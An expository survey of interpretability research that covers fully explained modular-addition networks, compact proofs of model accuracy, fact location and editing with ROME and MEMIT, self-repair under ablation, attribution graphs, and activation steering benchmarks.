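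One reason for working upward from the parts is that researchers have already found many interpretable mechanisms in large models. Another is that separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways, and more so as they grow, which would let researchers apply what they learn about one network to others. Simon and colleagues warn that the amount of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They also consider the work on mechanisms largely qualitative so far, and hope theory will establish when that work's assumptions hold.

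They propose a "mechanics" of training that would predict overall quantities and ignore most of the detail, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas. Some of its laws are simple. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is ½sw², where s measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step changes w to (1 − ηs)w, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η = 0.01 and s = 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w shrinks towards zero. With s = 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so its magnitude grows without limit. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which here is 200.

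A real network has billions of weights and a far more complicated error. But when researchers train a typical network on all its data at every step, the greatest curvature of its error rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays near there. They can therefore set a property of the whole network by choosing the learning rate, without knowing what any neuron does.

The error that remains after training is predictable too. Within a family of similar networks, it falls as a power law in the amount of computing, data or weights. If ten times as much computing cuts the error by 10%, the next tenfold increase should cut it by about 10% again. Researchers have also used theory to find a way of setting up networks so that the best learning rate hardly changes with their width, which lets developers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. In these cases, large networks behave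 like smaller ones in the respects that developers measured, although critics of interpretability often warn that a large system will not behave like a smaller version of itself.

Nobody can yet calculate in advance how steep the power law will be for a realistic network, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory that builds all the way up to language models to take a long time. The laws also describe averages, so a correct prediction of a model's average error doesn't show whether the model will help a particular user commit fraud. Simon and colleagues accept that their mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, work on circuits to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and they think all three will probably be necessary.

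## Small networks that were fully explained, 2023 to 2026

The disagreement about circuits would be easier to settle if someone had explained an entire network and shown what the explanation was useful for. Researchers have come close with a few tiny networks that each do a single task. The most studied ones do modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number and keeping only the remainder. For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

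### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. It had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

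The trained network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so 3 is 3/7 of a turn from the start and 5 is 5/7. Adding these angles gives 8/7 of a turn, which is the same place as 1/7, the position of 1.

The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which it combines using the standard trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For 3 and 5, this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, the cosine of 1/7 of a turn.

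The network then scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the combined angle. On this circle the right answer, 1, scores 1.00, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, each score 0.62. The gap is small, and using more circles widens it. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k/7 of a turn past the one before, and an answer's total score is the sum of cos(2πk(8 − c)/7) over the circles.

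| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The waves reinforce each other only at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. The network used only five of the 56 possible frequencies modulo 113, so the cancellation was uneven. Wrong answers received different scores, but the right answer still scored highest.

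### Checking the explanation

Unlike the researchers who disabled transistors in a games chip, Nanda and colleagues had a theory of what each part should do, so their ablations could have proved them wrong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the network's error sharply, as the theory implied. Removing everything except those five lowered the error by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency, the error rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

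The explanation let researchers improve the network with an edit based on its mechanism. It helped little in predicting or controlling the answers, because a computer can check all 12,769 possible sums almost instantly.

Predicting how training would go was harder. Nanda and colleagues used the explanation to measure how much of the circular mechanism had formed at each stage of training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until about 9,400. The jump in accuracy therefore had a gradual cause that the usual measurements missed. But the new measurements relied on the finished network's five frequencies, which nobody knew beforehand. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to forecast when such a jump would come.

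### One task, several explanations

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used another method. Attention in these networks gave both numbers equal weight, which left no easy way to multiply cosines and sines, so the networks averaged the two numbers' positions instead. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 4/7 of a turn, about 0.62 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 8/7 of a turn, again the position of 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock.

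The Pizza method is less reliable when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. If this is right, a researcher who has explained one network can't assume that the explanation fits a nearly identical one, even when both give the same answers.

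There was also a hole in these explanations. Researchers had described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled it in for the Pizza networks. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to approximately the area

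∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here φ runs over a full turn, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and k is 2π/59 times the frequency. The right-hand side is the score the method needs. In the network studied most closely, the rectangles' total area differed from the true area by 3% to 5%.

They also explained why the final scores of this supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. The neurons carried weaker waves at twice their main frequency, and these made up for the Pizza's weakness when the two numbers were nearly opposite.

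In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues questioned the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks, and looked closely at a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs formed almost identical discs in both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice. This may conflict less with Nanda and colleagues' account than it seems to, since their formulas describe the neurons' outputs and the discs describe the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also cite *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) for the claim that all these networks carry out approximate versions of a single, more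 abstract algorithm.

The explanation of a network that multiplies can depend on how the analyst orders the numbers. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to putting the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. If the numbers are placed around a circle in that order, multiplying them means adding their positions. For example, 3 is in position 1 and 5 is in position 5, so their product is the number in position 6, which is 1, the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. When the numbers are analysed in this order, the network uses only a few frequencies.

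Through all these revisions, nobody doubted that the networks could add. But researchers argued for several years about how a network with 512 neurons did it, even after one explanation had passed demanding ablation tests. Explaining a language model will probably be at least as difficult.

### From explanation to guarantee

A proof is a stricter test. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

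The networks' single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and then copies what it attends to. Given 20, 23, 22 and 5, it puts about 76% of its attention on 23.

You can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes a very long calculation but no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which used the mechanism to shorten the calculation. Each strategy produces a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Some of the results, averaged over the networks, are below.

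| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder accounting | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace one path with a simple approximation and bound its error crudely | 2 million | almost 0% |

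The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The network's structure lets the proof cover all inputs by examining those with at most three different numbers. The shorter proofs also assume the worst about how some parts of the network combine instead of checking.

A proof that assumes the worst case for each part of a network separately can guarantee far less than the true value. Suppose two parts depend on the same number y. One adds 10 to the score when y is 0 and nothing when y is 1, and the other does the reverse, so together they always add 10. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately guarantees only 0 + 0 = 0, because it allows y to be 0 and 1 at the same time. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by keeping track of how the parts vary together. This accounts for the difference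 between the 70.2% and 34.9% rows, and it required no more computing.

Small unexplained errors were a harder problem. Suppose 100 parts can each shift a score by up to 1 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, the total will typically be about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. In the real networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and replacing the product with a simple approximation causes a small error. When the researchers approximated each table separately, the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. Digital chips avoid the problem because every gate restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1, which keeps small errors from accumulating.

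Better explanations did tend to give better proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, on simplicity as well as accuracy. Yip and colleagues applied the same test to their rectangles. Without trying every input, they could guarantee only that the error was below a limit, which ranged from 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. The real error was at most 5%, so their explanation was good enough to rule out total failure but not to prove how accurate the calculation was.

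Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such a proof automatically for a small language model that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. It could in principle turn a crosscoder for any model into a proof, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. It did give meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons.

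Interactions between features cause part of the error. The proof treats each neuron as if only one feature drove it at a time, but in an ordinary crosscoder the largest feature supplied only about 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised that share to 80% but made its description of the activations about 20% less accurate. In one layer, when the researchers left just the largest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder kept only 10% of its performance, while one trained with a milder penalty kept 63%. A list of features can therefore describe a network's activations fairly well and still leave out much of what the next layer does with them.

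Gross and colleagues suggest accepting less than a proof and estimating the typical effect of the errors. This helps less against someone who searches for the rare input on which all the errors are in the same direction.

### What complexity theory rules out

Almost certainly, not even a cleverer method could verify every network quickly, and a small construction shows why. Suppose a network's inputs are switches, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its neurons replace negative results with zero. A neuron that computes 1 − A − B − C outputs 1 only if all three switches are off, which breaks the rule "at least one of these three must be on". A neuron that computes A + B + C − 2 outputs 1 only if all three are on, which breaks the rule "at least one of these three must be off". Now suppose the network has 300 switches, many such neurons, and a last neuron that subtracts the number of broken rules from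 1. The network outputs 1 only if the switches obey every rule.

This network can output 1 exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Computer scientists have no method that quickly determines, for every set of rules, whether such a setting exists, and if P ≠ NP, there is no such method. Unlike the undecidable questions about infinite grids, this question can always be answered by trying every setting, but 300 switches have about 10⁹⁰ settings, which is too many to try.

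Finding circuits has the same difficulty. A network could, for example, have four neurons and four inputs, with an output that is 1 whenever any neuron fires and should be 1 on every input.

- P fires on inputs 1 and 2.
- Q fires on inputs 3 and 4.
- R fires on inputs 1 and 3.
- S fires on inputs 2 and 4.

The smallest circuit that preserves the output has two neurons, which can be either P and Q or R and S. Removing any single neuron from the full network does not change the output. With thousands of neurons and inputs, finding the smallest circuit becomes the set cover problem, which belongs to the same family of hard problems as the switches. Researchers can look for a good circuit instead of the smallest one, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to provide provable guarantees for an automated search.

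These results limit what any method can guarantee for all networks, but they don't show how hard a particular network is to verify. If the switch network contained only rules of the form "at least one must be off", turning every switch off would satisfy them all, however many switches there were. Gross and colleagues' networks accept 16.8 million inputs, but knowing how attention worked allowed a short, useful proof. Training may leave similar structure in larger networks. Neither the general theorem nor the success with four numbers settles whether verifying a given language model is feasible.

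### Networks built to be explained

Developers could also choose networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were small enough to follow connection by connection, and their neurons often matched ideas a person would recognise.

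For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Chinchilla, the model whose circuit took a team at Google DeepMind months to find, has roughly a thousand times as many.

The OpenAI researchers also had early results suggesting that a sparse model could help explain an existing ordinary model. People could then keep using the ordinary model and avoid the loss of capability. But the explanation would apply to the ordinary model only to the extent that the two models compute their answers in the same way, and someone would have to check that separately.

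## Finding where a behaviour sits and editing it there, 2022 to 2026

No one has explained a whole language model as thoroughly as researchers explained the small networks that add numbers. A more modest plan is to find the components that produce one behaviour and change only those. If a model answers that the Space Needle is in Seattle, some of its weights must produce that answer, so it seems sensible to find those weights before trying to change the answer. Researchers have tested this plan mostly on simple facts, which are easy to check and to replace with false ones.

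### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each layer has attention heads and a block of neurons. Unlike the heads, the block works on one position in the text at a time. Every layer adds its results to a running total for each position, and the model makes its prediction from the final total at the last position.

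Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the first run, the researchers record every activation while the model answers "Seattle".
2. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the third, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

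They repeated the third run for each position and layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the blocks of neurons there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

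They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one table of weights in a block of neurons as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a key. A small memory might have two weights, 5 and 2, and return 5 times the first number in the key plus 2 times the second. The key (1, 0) then returns 5. Raising the first weight to 9 makes this key return 9. The key (0, 1) still returns 2, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the edited one, now returns 7 instead of 4.6.

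ROME does this on a much larger scale. To find the key for the Space Needle, it averages the activations at the end of the name over several short texts. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about how the model classifies the Space Needle. Finally, it calculates the weight change that links the key to that value with the least disturbance to other keys.

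After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL almost always rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer changed the target fact just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME worked best in the middle layers, as the average tracing results had suggested.

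### Editing where the fact is not

These averages could hide a mismatch for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore checked one by one 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduced correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability they could recover by restoring activations around each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how close it brought the false answer's probability to 100%.

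Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing found the fact, as they should have if finding a fact showed where to edit it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

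ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the test may not have been informative. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or on how much they damaged answers about similar subjects, and when they used another model and another method of locating facts.

The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing finds those five. An edit in a sixth layer, which played no part in the original answer, can change that answer by adding 10 to the score for "Paris". In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and noted that it fits poorly with evidence that swapping a transformer's layers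 badly damages it.

The override explanation also means the old fact may still be in the model. In the example, the five layers keep adding to the score for "Seattle", and a prompt that weakened the edit's effect might bring the old answer back.

Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, which seems more likely to require knowing where it is, along with strengthening a fact and two other kinds of edit. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most on an artificial task that, like tracing, added noise to the subject's name.

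Tracing was still useful for choosing the kind of component to edit. It pointed to the blocks of neurons and the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average. But it did not show which layer to edit for a particular fact. The experiments covered short English prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other behaviours or larger models.

### Related facts

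ROME can edit a model so that it completes a sentence about the Space Needle as if the tower were in Paris. A person who had learned this would also change their answer to "Which country is the Space Needle in?", but edited models often do not.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited facts in GPT-J and asked questions that combined two facts. For example, they might change the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower and then ask which country the tallest building is in. With the edit in layer 5, the model named the new building 92.5% of the time and gave the right country for that building 90.8% of the time. It answered the combined question correctly 28.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 84% expected if it had simply chained the two answers.

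Part of the problem is timing. Earlier research found that language models tend to work out the intermediate answer in early layers and use it in later ones. If an editor changes the second fact in an early layer, the model may pass that layer before it has worked out which building to look up. As this predicts, He and colleagues found that moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 cut accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% when they changed the first fact, but raised it from 3.9% to 10.0% when they changed the second.

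They then put copies of the edit in six layers, which raised average accuracy on the combined questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. In a separate test, the model kept the true answer for similar subjects only 17.0% of the time, down from 76.3%, and its writing became much more repetitive.

Even unedited models sometimes fail to chain facts, so the edit may not explain the whole gap. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares edited models with the same models using their original facts. On hard two-step questions, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 30% accuracy. A method that wrote each new fact in a form the second step could use did better than the unedited model did on the original chains. Knowing how the model reads a fact improved the edit in a way that knowing the fact's location had not.

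Editing methods can fail on facts that follow logically from an edit, as well as on combining facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three methods got between 19% and 26% of these logical consequences right in tests.

The usual tests also made editing look more reliable than it was. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests gave the model the correct earlier words of an answer before checking the next word, and cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. If the new answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model received "Horacio" even if it would have written another name, and anything false it added after the name did not count. When Yang and colleagues let the models write their own answers to ordinary questions, average success across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME's success rate was 58.5%.

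### Thousands of edits

Facts keep changing, so a company that used editing would have to do it repeatedly. The miniature memory shows why this is difficult. After the first edit its weights are 9 and 2, and the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 7. If that key should now return 3, the smallest change that works lowers the weights to 6.6 and −1.2. But the key (1, 0) then returns 6.6 instead of 9, so the second edit damages the first. An editor who solved for both facts together would choose weights of 9 and −3, which give both correct answers. But the key (0, 1), which nobody meant to change, would then return −3 instead of 2.

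In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 2,000 edits to a version of Llama 3, in rounds of 100, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once. The model stayed stable at first, deteriorated quickly after about 1,000 edits, and had almost completely collapsed by the end, losing general language skills as well as edited facts. The edits had gradually disturbed a small set of directions in the weights that much of the model's general ability depended on. When the researchers removed the part of each edit that affected those directions, models remained usable for much longer, in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

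*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves for all the facts together. Its method keeps a running record of past edits, so in the simplest case each new edit gives the same weights as starting again and making every edit at once. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer 91.3% of the time and still did well on general tests. However, on the same set of facts it succeeded on only 49.0% of rephrased prompts, and it scored 8.8% on keeping its original answers to unrelated prompts. That last score was already only 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so most of this weakness did not come from the long run of edits.

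An edited model can also pass the usual tests and still have become worse at judging evidence. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-weight model and then asked it about unedited facts. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% with MEMIT and to 47.1% with a gentle form of fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned model's score on a general multiple-choice test did not change. In a related test, random weight changes of the same size did almost no harm to the model's judgement, so the damage came from the specific changes made by editing. The paper is a single-author preprint, and on a second model the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

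### Redundancy and self-repair

Hase and colleagues' explanation implies that different layers can do the same job. This redundancy also makes it hard to learn what a component does by removing it.

Suppose a system's output is y = max(a, b), the larger of two components' signals, and both signals are 1. If a researcher switches off either component alone, the output stays at 1 because the other signal is still 1. Switching off both reduces the output to 0, even though adding up the two separate effects would predict no change.

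Adding up the separate effects can also overstate the total. If the output were the smaller of the two signals, switching off either one would reduce it from 1 to 0. The two effects would then add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1. The games-chip experiment had the same limitation, since it disabled only one transistor at a time.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found redundancy in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated those heads, the model's preference for "Mary" barely fell, because "backup heads" that had contributed little before began copying the name instead. Someone who ablated only a backup head would probably have concluded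 that it had little to do with the task.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported similar self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the model's training had not randomly switched off components, a practice that would have meant the model had to learn to cope without them.

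Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected. If removing a head that adds 10 to the right answer's score lowers that score by only 3, the other components have supplied the missing 7. On another prompt they might supply only 2, or overcorrect by supplying 12.

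Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that an ablation measures the combined effect of losing a component and of the rest of the system's response to that loss. In their zebra finch example, the response made a brain region look *more* important. Silencing the region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but their singing recovers after permanent damage to it.

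Anand found another joint effect when testing MEMIT's edits, which changed the weights in five layers. The edits made the model worse at telling when to trust a document and when to trust its memory. One measure of this ability, the spread of the model's preferences between the two, shrank by 38%. Applying the change in any single layer had almost no effect, and the five separate effects added up to about 3%, so checking the layers one at a time would have missed the problem.

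### Attribution graphs

Researchers can try to follow a whole computation from the prompt to the answer instead of removing components. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their attribution graphs show which features influenced which others on a single prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) groups such work under circuit discovery with replacement models.

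The replacement model is a copy in which more interpretable features replace the blocks of neurons. A second network learns these features by imitating what the neurons do. Since the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add a correction for each prompt that makes the copy's calculation match the original's exactly. They also hold fixed which parts of the prompt each attention head draws on. These steps make it simple to calculate how much one active feature influences another, and the researchers draw the strongest influences as arrows.

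For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph had therefore identified an intermediate step that they could change with a predictable result.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A developer who wants to know how the model will behave in general therefore cannot assume that the graphs will clearly explain its response to a randomly chosen prompt.

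Even a perfect graph for one prompt would not describe the model on every prompt. Suppose again that the output is the larger of two signals, and that on one prompt a = 2 and b = 1. A correct trace attributes the output of 2 entirely to a. Switching off a lowers the output by only 1, because b is then the larger signal, though the trace alone would suggest a drop of 2. On another prompt, where b = 3, a correct trace would attribute the output entirely to b.

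An attribution graph has the same limitation. It leaves out features that were inactive on the prompt but might become active on another prompt or after an intervention. Its corrections are also specific to the prompt, and because it holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. To make a claim about all prompts, researchers would have to show that the same path appears across them or find out what determines which path the model uses.

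### Changing several components together

Defenders of this research can reply that these are faults of particular experiments. The researcher with two redundant signals can find out how they work by switching off both. Neuroscientists did something similar with mice that had to remember which movement to make next. According to Hu and colleagues, the brain activity that prepared the movement recovered quickly when the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, but did not recover in time when they silenced it in both. Only the two tests together showed that each side could maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

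But the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can test all of these pairs and triples on a small model, but not on every kind of prompt, and they can't test every larger group. They need a theory to predict which combinations are worth testing, as Yan and colleagues had for the worm's neurons.

Better units of analysis might reduce the number of combinations. If ten heads do the same job, it may be easier to treat them as one component. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even when different heads carry it out. They cite a similar finding about sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at a time. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately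 on the same model may find different individual features that together cover the same broad set of directions. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

Editing a fact together with the facts connected to it has already improved results. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this. It scored 9.4% higher than the best competing method on questions that required two to four steps, and its advantage was largest on the four-step questions. But the test supplied the list of connected facts. Outside the test, someone updating a fact, such as who runs a company, would first have to work out which other facts depend on it.

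## Signals that can be read but do not steer, 2023 to 2026

Editing a fact changes a model's weights permanently. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually look for a direction along which the model represents some property, such as whether a statement is true, and push the activations along it. This assumes that a direction good for reading a property is also good for changing what the model does. Tests on small language models have found that this holds in a few cases and fails in many.

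### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose a layer produces only two activations for each film review. The first is higher by 1 if the review is positive, but it also rises with the review's length. The second rises with length in the same way but doesn't depend on whether the review is positive.

| Review | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Short, negative | 2 | 2 |
| Short, positive | 3 | 2 |
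| Long, negative | 5 | 5 |
| Long, positive | 6 | 5 |

The simplest method is the difference of means. The positive reviews average (4.5, 3.5) and the negative ones (3.5, 3.5), so the difference is (1, 0). A researcher reads a review with this direction by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results, which here leaves just the first activation. This direction separates positive from negative reviews poorly, because the long negative review scores 5 and the short positive one only 3.

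A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, would do better by learning the direction (1, −1). This direction subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of length, so every positive review scores 1 and every negative review scores 0.

A researcher can steer with either direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. The effect depends on how later layers use the two activations. If later layers add them, a push along the probe's direction changes nothing, because the first activation rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. A push along the difference of means raises the sum by 1. If later layers subtract one activation from the other, the probe's direction works better. A researcher cannot tell from the table of reviews whether later layers add or subtract.

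A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features at once from unlabelled text. For each feature, it learns one set of numbers for calculating how active the feature is and another for rebuilding the model's activations from the features. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, often by using another language model. To steer the model, they set a feature to a chosen level and use the autoencoder to convert it back into activations.

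### Promising demonstrations

In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. In a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that the demonstration was qualitative, without systematic measurements or comparisons with other methods.

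Other researchers found that a single direction could control a whole kind of behaviour, such as whether a model declines a request. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues recount in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) that the same difference of means both distinguished two kinds of request and changed how the model responded to them. Pushing along directions associated with truth made models answer more honestly, and later work found directions for traits of a model's persona. Many readers concluded from these results that the direction that detects a behaviour generally controls it too.

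### AxBench and the sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the same tasks. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from the labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods that needed examples received 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not.

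In the reading test, the methods had to detect the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method steered it to include the concept. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is pulled down sharply by a low score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the combined score 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scored 0 if it ignored the instruction.

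Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, and fine-tuning came second. The difference of means was among the best methods for reading concepts. The sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains a single direction to both read and steer, and it was competitive at both.

The comparison was not quite even, because the other methods learned each concept from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder depended on an existing label for its feature. If the label was wrong, the autoencoder would fail because the feature represented something else. Bhalla and colleagues also suspected labelling errors in their own tests. They steered four models with up to 8 billion weights on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of an introduction to a haiku, which left room for almost any topic. Even with these prompts,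 steering often made the text less coherent, and a simple request in the prompt worked better.

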